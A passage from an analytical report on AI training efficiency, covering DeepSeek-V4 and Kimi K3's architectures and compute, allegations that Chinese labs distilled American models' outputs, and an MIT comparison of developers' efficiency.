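| V3.2 | at least 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 65.5 | 28.3 | 62.8 | 60.5 | 40.2 |
| V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 68.3 | 30.1 | 69.5 | 57.4 | 44.7 |
| V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 73.5 | 55.2 | 76.8 | 64.5 | 51.5 |

In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on 17 of 24 benchmarks with about 1.4 times less training compute. This figure is a lower bound on the efficiency gain, because V4-Flash surpassed V3.2 on most benchmarks. Matching V3.2 with the new recipe would have taken less than the 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train V4-Flash, but nobody has measured how much less. DeepSeek also trained V4-Flash on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, compared with 400 for V3. A larger model trained on fewer tokens would probably have reached the same scores with less training compute.

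Comparing the two V4 models gives a rough estimate of the full gain, because they share most of their recipe and differ mainly in size. V4-Pro used 3.9 times as much compute as V4-Flash and scored 5.2 points higher on MMLU-Pro. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, a V4 model could have matched V3.2 on that test with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a gain of 2.9×. The same calculation for MATH gives 0.8×, a slight loss, because V4-Flash did worse than V3.2 there. At the historical rate of 3× a year, the gain over the sixteen months between V3 and V4 would be 4.3×. These estimates give no sign that DeepSeek beat the historical rate, but they are too uncertain to show that it fell behind.

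V4.1-Flash is a better comparison because its results are closer to the older model's. DeepSeek reports that its base model is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and 5% to 10% better on held-out tests. It has 16 billion active parameters when generating text and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, so training took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.2 times less than V4-Pro. The models came out five months apart. Over that time, progress of 3× a year would reduce the compute needed by 1.6×, and progress of 10× a year would reduce it by 2.6×. DeepSeek credits better training data for part of the improvement. V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion parameters in a lookup memory, which add capacity for very little computation.

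### Cheaper running and higher capability

Sparse and compressed attention reduce the compute a model needs to process long texts, but they don't make it more knowledgeable or better at reasoning at a given length. They can raise capability indirectly by making longer reasoning practical. At its maximum reasoning setting, V4-Flash reached a Codeforces rating of 3,052, ahead of V4-Pro's 2,919 at the next setting down. Longer reasoning helped much less with factual knowledge. V4-Flash scored 34.1 on SimpleQA Verified at its maximum setting, while V4-Pro scored 45.0 without reasoning. DeepSeek estimated that even V4-Pro at its maximum setting was three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning.

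Cheaper generation also lowers the cost of post-training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write huge numbers of long answers. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for V3.2's post-training as for its pre-training, so lower running costs increasingly reduce training costs too.

It is less clear how much Chinese chips contributed. DeepSeek developed a method that overlaps computation with communication between the model's experts, and tested it on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. The method ran ordinary workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as its baselines, and DeepSeek published the code for the Nvidia version. The tests show that DeepSeek can run an important part of V4 on Huawei hardware, but its report does not identify the chips it used to train the model.

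## Kimi K3 and a claimed 2.5-fold gain in a year

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, three months after DeepSeek-V4 and a year after K2. K3 is an open-weight mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and it handles images as well as texts of up to a million tokens. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* launch post, K3 has about 2.5 times K2's "overall scaling efficiency", meaning that K2's recipe would need about 2.5 times as much compute for the same result. K3 is also far larger than K2, so its good results alone don't confirm that figure.

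| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Layers with full attention | 61 | 24 |
| Experts per layer (used per token) | 384 (8) | 896 (16) |
| Width of each expert's input | 7,168 | 3,584 |

In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calls K3 "essentially a scaled-up production version" of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot released in October 2025 to test the design. Both models use three layers of an attention method that needs less compute for every layer of full attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) points out that Moonshot kept this pattern while increasing the number of parameters 58-fold.

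### A memory of fixed size

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) replaces the growing KV cache with a matrix S of fixed size. In K3, S has 128 × 128 numbers in each attention head, and it works as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. For each new token, the model computes the usual query q, key k and value v, plus 128 retention factors α and a write strength β. It then updates S in three steps:

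S ← Diag(α) S (forget)

S ← S − β k(kᵀS) (erase)

S ← S + β k vᵀ (write)

Together, these make the update rule

Sₜ = (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) Diag(αₜ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜvₜᵀ

The output is Sᵀq. Forgetting shrinks each row of S by its own factor. Erasing removes the value that S returns for the new token's key, and writing puts the new value in its place. If S returns 5 for a key and a new token has the same key with a value of 8, adding the new value would make S return 13. Without forgetting, KDA makes S return 8 when β = 1 and 6.5 when β = 0.5.

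Most of this comes from earlier work. DeltaNet introduced the erase step, and Gated DeltaNet added a single forgetting rate for the whole matrix. Moonshot then gave each of the 128 rows its own rate. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, from the engineering newsletter codepointer, explains that this lets one row hold information for a whole document while another loses its contents within a few tokens.

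Updating S one token at a time would use AI chips inefficiently, because their fastest units only multiply matrices by matrices. Moonshot's software therefore processes tokens in blocks of 16, which gives the same result. For K3, Moonshot stopped the retention factors from falling below 0.0067. In Kimi Linear, these factors could get so close to zero that some intermediate numbers did not fit the 16-bit format, and the program had to compute those parts with a slower method.

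A matrix of fixed size can't keep every detail of a long text, so K3 retains full attention in 24 of its 93 layers. These layers use DeepSeek's latent attention, with cache entries the same size as V3's. For a text of a million tokens, K3 needs about 28 GB, compared with 107 GB if every layer used latent attention. This 3.8-fold saving is close to the 75% reduction that *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives for Kimi Linear. KDA's matrices take up about 0.2 GB whatever the length of the text, so below about 2,900 tokens K3 uses more memory than it would with latent attention in every layer. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a much smaller model, needs only 0.9 GB for a million tokens.

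### Tests of KDA outside Moonshot

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed outside test in *Complex KDA*. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and measured average accuracy on nine common-sense tests. A model with only KDA layers scored 54.1%, and one with K3's three-to-one mixture scored 53.9%. Their table gives 50.9% for a transformer, but that number comes from another paper, whose training recipe gave KDA only 52.3%. In that other paper, KDA beat the transformer by 1.4 points and Gated DeltaNet by 0.2, so Moonshot's separate forgetting rates seem to matter less than the ideas it adopted from others.

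The same experiments show why K3 needs some full attention. On FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, the model with only KDA layers scored 30.4%, while the model that mixed KDA and full attention layers scored 64.8%.

Siems and colleagues also compared scaling laws for KDA and a transformer. KDA had the lower prediction error at every scale, and the transformer did not overtake it when the models were trained on more text per parameter, though results from the smaller models suggested that the advantage might shrink a little. This is good evidence that KDA helps at more than one model size, but these models are far smaller than K3. However, one-layer models with standard KDA failed to track three objects being shuffled once the sequence was much longer than in training. Allowing negative retention factors and a larger β fixed this but reduced speed by 3% to 4%, and made no clear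 difference to performance on ordinary language tasks.

There is less direct evidence about texts of a million tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) criticizes Moonshot for supporting its claim with benchmark scores rather than measurements of how attention behaves inside the model. This is a fair criticism of the explanation, but users will care more about the scores. Other developers, including Zhipu and the South Korean company Upstage, have since adopted KDA.

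### What K3.1 Pro changed

KDA leaves a large amount of computation in K3's 24 full-attention layers, where every new token still attends to the whole text. Moonshot addressed this in K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November 2026. Raschka reports that the new model keeps all 69 KDA layers and replaces latent attention in the other 24 with the sparse attention from DeepSeek-V3.2, with the same limit of 2,048 tokens.

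The rough count of operations used above for DeepSeek-V4 shows how much this matters. Reading one entry takes about 210,000 operations in each of K3's full-attention layers. If K3.1 Pro's indexer is the same size as DeepSeek's and the rest of the model is unchanged, the totals in billions of operations per generated token are:

| Length of text | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
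| 8,000 tokens | 110 | 250 | 220 |
| 128,000 tokens | 132 | 850 | 270 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 295 | 5,200 | 600 |

At a million tokens, K3 needs about 18 times as much computation as V4-Pro. K3.1 Pro needs only about twice as much as V4-Pro, roughly in line with its larger number of active parameters. The change doesn't shrink the cache, because the indexer may pick any earlier token at a later step.

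### Choosing among earlier layers

The standard residual stream gives every earlier layer's output the same weight, so in a deep model an early layer's output becomes a small part of a large sum. DeepSeek-V4 uses several parallel streams, while Moonshot's Attention Residuals let each layer choose how much weight to give each earlier output. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as

aₗ = Σᵢ αₗᵢ vᵢ, where αₗᵢ = exp(qₗ · norm(vᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(qₗ · norm(vⱼ))

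Here vᵢ is the output of an earlier layer i, v₀ is the original token representation, and norm scales each output to a standard size so that large outputs don't automatically get more weight. The query qₗ is a list of numbers that layer l learns in training. It is the same for every token, but the outputs differ from token to token, so the weights do too.

The full version must keep every layer's output in memory. K3 uses a version that needs less memory, which divides the 93 layers into seven blocks of 12 and one of nine and adds up the outputs within each block. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), each layer can then draw on at most nine sources.

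Moonshot reported that a model with this block version matches a standard model trained with 1.25× as much compute. An outside test supports a gain of about that size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model, found that block Attention Residuals lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. If the loss was between 1.6 and 2, Moonshot's fitted scaling curve for Muon implies a gain of about 1.2×. Accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K rose by 4.9 points. Raschka puts the overhead of training K3 this way at about 4%, which reduces the gain only slightly.

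Other changes to the same part of the model help about as much. DeepSeek's parallel streams gave a gain of roughly 1.25×, before counting their extra training time. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) reports 1.3× for another design, in models of up to 626 million parameters. These are probably alternative ways to fix one problem, so a developer who combined all three should not expect a 2× gain.

### More and narrower experts

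Besides two shared experts, each of K3's layers has more than twice as many experts as K2's and uses twice as many for each token. This was practical because Moonshot made the experts narrower. K3 compresses each token's representation from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts, then expands their combined output again. Sending a token to 16 experts at half the width moves 57,344 numbers, the same number as sending it to eight experts at full width. Raschka notes that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses essentially the same latent mixture of experts.

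DeepSeek-V3 spreads work evenly across experts by adjusting their scores in fixed steps. This works less well with nearly 900 experts, because small steps take effect too slowly and large ones overshoot. K3 instead uses the scores from the latest batch to calculate the adjustments that would have given each expert an exactly equal share of the tokens. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives an example with eight tokens and four experts, in which the method changes the loads from 4, 3, 1 and 0 tokens to 2 each.

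K3 is only slightly sparser than K2. It uses 1.8% of its experts for each token, compared with 2.1% for K2, and the share of all parameters that are active rose from 3.1% to 3.7%. The 16 chosen experts account for about 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters, since K3's attention layers and shared experts are also large. *Kimi K2* reports a 1.15× gain from going from one expert in 32 to one in 48. If that trend continues, going from one in 48 to one in 56 would add about 1.05×.

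### How Moonshot measured the 2.5×

According to Neurohive, Moonshot compared the two recipes by their prediction error on held-out text, and K3's reached the same error with about 2.5 times fewer FLOP. Moonshot had first retuned the batch size, learning rate, number of tokens per parameter and model shape to suit the new design.

This is a better measure than a comparison of benchmark scores, because post-training can't affect it. Its main weakness is that, as with Muon, a gain measured on small models may be smaller at 2.8 trillion parameters. Training a model of K3's size with K2's recipe would be very expensive, so developers normally fit such curves to smaller models and extend them. The launch post doesn't give the model sizes used.

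It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the architecture. The launch post credits the structural changes "together with refined training and data recipes", while Moonshot AI's later *Kimi K3* model card mentions only the architecture. Neither gives a breakdown. If the gains from Attention Residuals (1.25×) and extra sparsity (1.05×) multiply, together they would explain about 1.3×. That leaves about 1.9× for KDA, the narrower experts, a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately, the new settings and the data.

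KDA's share is particularly hard to guess. It saves the most computation on long texts, and Moonshot kept those to a small part of the training budget, so KDA must contribute mainly by lowering the error at ordinary lengths, as it did for Siems and colleagues. Retuning could account for a good deal of the gain. For instance, after searching separately for the best settings of each schedule, Moonshot found that lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve gave a lower final error than holding it steady and lowering it at the end. Such improvements count as progress, but a developer who copied K3's architecture wouldn't get them automatically.

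A 2.5× gain in twelve months is slightly below the historical rate of 3× a year. It means the compute needed halved every 9.1 months, well within the range of the historical estimate. The comparison is fair because both figures leave out post-training. So even if Moonshot's number is exactly right, K3's pre-training recipe improved at about the usual pace.

### How much came from size

K3 needs 3.2 times as much compute per training token as K2, because it has 3.2 times as many active parameters. Its total training compute also depends on the number of tokens, which the launch post and the model card leave out. Three assumptions give a plausible range:

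| Assumed training text | Tokens | Training FLOP | Compute relative to K2 | Effective compute relative to K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as K2 | 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.2× | 8× |
| As much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.8× | 17× |
| As much per active parameter as K2 | 50 trillion | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 10.2× | 26× |

The last column multiplies the growth in compute by Moonshot's 2.5×. On a logarithmic scale, where the two factors add, extra compute accounts for 56% of the growth in effective compute in the first case and 72% in the last. The 56% figure is probably too low, because a developer that triples the size of its model would normally train it on more text as well, and DeepSeek had already used 33 trillion tokens for a model with half as many active parameters.

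K3 did very well in outside tests. The Artificial Analysis index combines many benchmarks, while GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase rate models by comparing their output on office work. Vals AI runs the two specialist tests.

| Outside test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 57.1 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 55.7 | 51.1 |
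| GDPval-AA v2 | 1,686 | 1,747 | 1,736 | 1,593 | 1,510 |
| AA-Briefcase | 1,548 | 1,583 | 1,495 | 1,354 | 1,260 |
| CorpFin v2 (finance) | 71.6 | 71.8 | 64.4 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Legal Research Bench | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 43.8 | 31.3 |

K3 also took first place on WebDev Arena, where people compare websites built by different models without knowing which model built each one. Moonshot's own tests are less reliable as comparisons. On SWE-Marathon, for example, K3 beat Claude Fable 5 42 to 35, but Fable's safeguards sent 35% of the tasks to a fallback, which may have lowered its score. K3 was clearly behind on research-level questions, scoring 43.5 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, ten points below Fable.

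Commentators explain these results differently. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, focuses on the 2.5× gain and describes the components behind it at length. Raschka describes K3 as a scaled-up Kimi Linear, which puts more emphasis on size. Moonshot also argued for size in its technical report. It noted that open models had stayed near a trillion parameters while post-training grew more sophisticated, and warned that this would leave them further behind the best closed models.

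K3's size probably mattered more than its training recipe. Even on the assumption least favourable to this view, K3 used 3.2 times K2's compute, while the recipe gave a gain of at most 2.5×. But the two effects are hard to separate completely, because some of the new methods exist to make a model this large trainable. K3's price also reflects its size. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) observes that DeepSeek sold R1 as a cheap substitute, but Moonshot did not do the same with K3. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, nearly seven times R1's price. K3 could still be cheaper per task than its American rivals. On Moonshot's own coding benchmark, it finished four points behind Fable at 38% of the cost, though the cost comparison depends on what each company charges.

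Post-training also changed a great deal between the two models, and neither size nor the 2.5× figure accounts for that change. The original K2 answered without a long chain of thought, while K3 always reasons first. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models, one for each combination of three kinds of task and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into K3. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs as well.

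## How much is borrowed from American models' outputs

If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, some of K3's apparent efficiency comes from Anthropic's work, because estimates of K3's training compute leave out the compute used to train Claude. American companies and the US government accuse most of the leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. Their accusations show roughly how much text these developers collected, but it is much harder to tell how much it improved their models.

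### How distillation hides compute

In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the probability p(x) that the teacher gives to every possible next token x. If q(x) is the student's own probability, training minimizes

loss = −Σ p(x) × log q(x)

Customers of a closed model see only its text, so a rival has to train on the tokens that the teacher actually wrote:

loss = −log q(written token)

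Distillation in this sense is ordinary training on text generated by another model. The American AI researcher Nathan Lambert says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name.

A model can learn a lot from another model's text alone. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) classes this as plain training on the teacher's text, although Epoch AI describes it as matching R1's probabilities. The examples come to about 4 billion tokens, so training a 7-billion-parameter model on them once takes 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP (6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹)). Training R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 20,000 times as much, and a compute estimate for the student model includes none of it.

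That compute doesn't add to the cost of following R1, but a developer trying to reach R1's level first would have had to pay for it.

### Allegations since 2025

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused the company of extracting the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI took the complaint to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms restrict training competing models on Claude's outputs. It said the three companies had concentrated on reasoning, programming and tool use. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had done the same (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of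 running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). In September it published much larger figures (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026).

| Announced | Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million |
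| June 2026 | Alibaba | April to June 2026 | nearly 29 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

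All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and supports export controls. The numbers cover such different periods that they can't be used to rank the developers.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

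The advisory can't be right that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the teachers of V3 and R1, because both came out months after R1. They could have helped to train only later updates of DeepSeek's models.

Chinese researchers have documented some of their own distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write multilingual training material for smaller Qwen models.

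### Replies and restrictions

DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-written text.

On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the US agencies' claims groundless (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had made a similar defence in private talks in July, but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment on Anthropic's June accusation (Chen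 and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

Anthropic has since made Claude harder to distill with new defences, which mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that these defences cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts.

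These measures may already have had an effect. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This evidence is thin, but it is the most direct so far that a leading Chinese developer relied on American models' outputs.

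### What DeepSeek-R1's students learned

DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen shows most clearly what distillation can do, because the teacher, the students and the test scores are all public. Epoch AI collected the scores below. The students' compute figures are based on the assumption that Alibaba trained every size on 18 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen2.5-72B.

| Model | Training FLOP | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
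|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student model took about as much compute as R1 and did worse on every test. The smaller ones saved compute, at least in mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek-V3's score of 39.2 on the AIME with about 4.4 times less compute, though part of that gain comes from writing long chains of thought, which V3 doesn't normally do.

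Distillation seems to help developers with weak base models most. With reinforcement learning alone, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47% on the AIME in DeepSeek's tests and 50% with ByteDance's DAPO. When trained on R1's answers instead, it reached 72.6%. R1-Zero, built on V3's much larger base model, reached 77.9% with reinforcement learning alone.

### Why MATH and GPQA give different answers

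Epoch AI estimates that distillation from R1 reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach a given GPQA score severalfold, and the compute needed to reach a given MATH score by several orders of magnitude. Both estimates come from the same student models and the same training text.

Part of the explanation is that a student can learn the methods for solving MATH problems from worked examples, while GPQA's science questions also require a lot of factual knowledge. Models acquire that knowledge mostly in pre-training, and small models have less room to store it. The smallest student scores 13 points lower than R1 on MATH and 38 points lower on GPQA. Its GPQA score of 33.8% is not far above the 25% it would get by guessing.

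The way researchers convert scores into compute widens the difference. They ask how much more compute an ordinary model would need to make the same improvement. If scores normally rise by s points for every tenfold increase in compute, an improvement of Δ points counts as a gain of

gain = 10^(Δ/s)

With s = 10, a 5-point improvement corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 3×, and a 30-point improvement to a gain of 1,000×. A large jump on a single test can therefore produce a very large estimated gain, even if the model has improved at little else. MATH is also too easy to separate these models well. The 7-billion-parameter student is 24 points behind R1 on the harder AIME problems, compared with under 5 on MATH.

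### The gain across many skills

For a broader estimate, Epoch AI looked at models that did well on many tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the American research institute Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and therefore about a sixth of the compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a 6× reduction in compute.

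OpenAI's "mini" models also give some idea of how much a small model can gain by learning from a larger one. Epoch AI thinks, based on their speed, that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on some other tests, especially ones that require a lot of knowledge.

Epoch AI guesses from this evidence that distillation cuts the compute needed across a broad range of skills by several times, but probably by less than ten times. This seems about right, though the evidence is weak. If progress is 10× a year, a gain of 3× to 5× would equal about six to eight months of progress.

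How much a student gains also depends on which outputs it can get. Anthropic trained students on Claude Opus 4.8's outputs and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. A student given the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems, while one given only summaries solved 71.8%, according to Xu Chao in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report. Hiding the reasoning therefore removes much of the benefit. But both students were trained on Claude's outputs, so the comparison doesn't measure the full effect of distillation.

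### Whether distillation drives Chinese progress

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The US agencies go further, and a US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor among several.

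The companies appear to value the data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The amounts have also become very large. If an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. However, some exchanges may have had other purposes, since the US agencies report that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work.

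Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial, though in February he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but that judgement is out of date, because DeepSeek's 14-day total in July was about 80 times larger.

His main argument is that in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace them. Generating those attempts takes most of the computation. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that a teacher's outputs mostly help at the start of post-training, when they give the student basic reasoning habits or introduce it to a new field. The developer then has to build practice tasks, filter more data and run the reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the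 best teacher, and a teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse.

Beren Millidge of the American AI company Zyphra agrees with him in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He points out that American companies pay human experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same. He argues that Chinese developers distill models mainly because it is cheaper. He also cites R1-Zero as proof that a model can learn to reason without borrowed examples.

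This argument is strong for developers that already have a good base model, but it understates the value of a teacher model for other developers, as the Qwen experiment shows. A teacher may also help during reinforcement learning. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and that distillers use Claude to generate practice tasks. Lambert replies that such grading is messy and that the sample counts were very small.

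The disagreement is sharpest over Kimi K3. The US agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have much effect, and wrote in Interconnects that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Anthropic found one case of someone distilling a Fable- or Mythos-class model, but this doesn't show how much such data helped K3.

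Distillation has probably helped Chinese developers catch up faster, especially in programming and tool use, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is the core of their progress. It can't account for most of the efficiency gains described in the earlier sections. Outside researchers have reproduced gains from Muon, Kimi Delta Attention and hyper-connections by training models with and without them, without using a teacher model's answers. Distillation is a more serious problem when comparing finished models.

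### Western models with Chinese teachers

American developers also borrow from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently but began post-training with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Millidge writes that Zyphra distills other models too. Sequoia sees a legal asymmetry, because American developers may learn from open Chinese models, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit others from using their models' outputs in the same way.

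These cases make it misleading to treat American models only as teachers and Chinese models only as students. If a Western model learned from Kimi K2.5, and Kimi had learned from Claude, it would be hard to tell how much of the result came from each developer. Stylistic similarities don't resolve this. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of characteristic phrases that suggested DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google's, but Epoch AI was unsure how much weight to give it.

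### Separating borrowed gains from original ones

The best test would be an ablation, in which a developer post-trains the same base model twice with equal compute, once with American models' outputs and once without. Outside researchers could try this with an open-weight base model, although few could afford reinforcement learning on the scale of a leading laboratory. They would also need a base model whose pre-training text contained little AI-written material, and such models are increasingly hard to find.

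Comparing base models on recent human-written text would also help, because post-training can't affect the result. It wouldn't rule out borrowing entirely, since developers now use synthetic text in pre-training too. Moonshot, for example, had a model rewrite some of K2's training text. To rule it out, developers would have to disclose which models wrote the synthetic text and how much of it they used.

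Testing a model in fields its developer did not try to distill would give further evidence. A model that got most of its ability from another model's outputs should do much better on the kinds of programming tasks it was trained to copy than on unfamiliar problems of similar difficulty, while one whose developer has strong methods of its own should improve more evenly.

ByteDance offers a rough natural comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro is inefficient for its size. ByteDance has good methods, having helped develop DAPO and invented hyper-connections, so the lack of distillation is a plausible explanation for the inefficiency. However, this evidence is weak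 because it rests on a guess about one model.

Anthropic's new defences could provide a better test, because they take away American outputs without changing Chinese developers' methods. But a US rule restricting Chinese companies' access to computing power in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, less than six weeks after Anthropic announced the defences. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the defences or the rule caused it.

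## A statistical comparison of developers' efficiency

A few well-known models may not be typical of their developers. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Matthias Mertens and two colleagues at MIT therefore compare 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and estimate how efficiently ten major developers turn training compute into benchmark scores. Three of the ten are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and 01-AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Yi models. DeepSeek comes last, but probably only because the researchers counted far too much compute for its models.

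### How the comparison works

Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models that Hugging Face ran until March 2025. The main benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The researchers collected the numbers of training tokens by hand, calculated training compute C with the usual formula, and fitted this equation to the scores:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

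Here y is a model's score after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of that score, which is 0 at 50% and has no upper limit. The term δ has one value for each of three release periods and captures progress shared by the whole field. The term ν has one value for each developer, and ε is the remainder for each model. The slope β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.789, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%, for example.

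A developer's coefficient ν raises the score by as much as multiplying its compute by some factor M would. Setting β × log₁₀ M equal to ν gives

M = 10^(ν/β)

Qwen's coefficient is 0.667, so its factor is 10^(0.667/0.789), or 7. The table gives all ten factors relative to a group of small developers.

| Developer | Coefficient (standard error) | Efficiency factor | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
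| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61× | 41× to 92× |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60× | 37× to 99× |
| 01-AI | 1.071 (0.159) | 23× | 9× to 57× |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13× | 0.2× to 950× |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10× | 0.2× to 550× |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9× | 0.2× to 380× |
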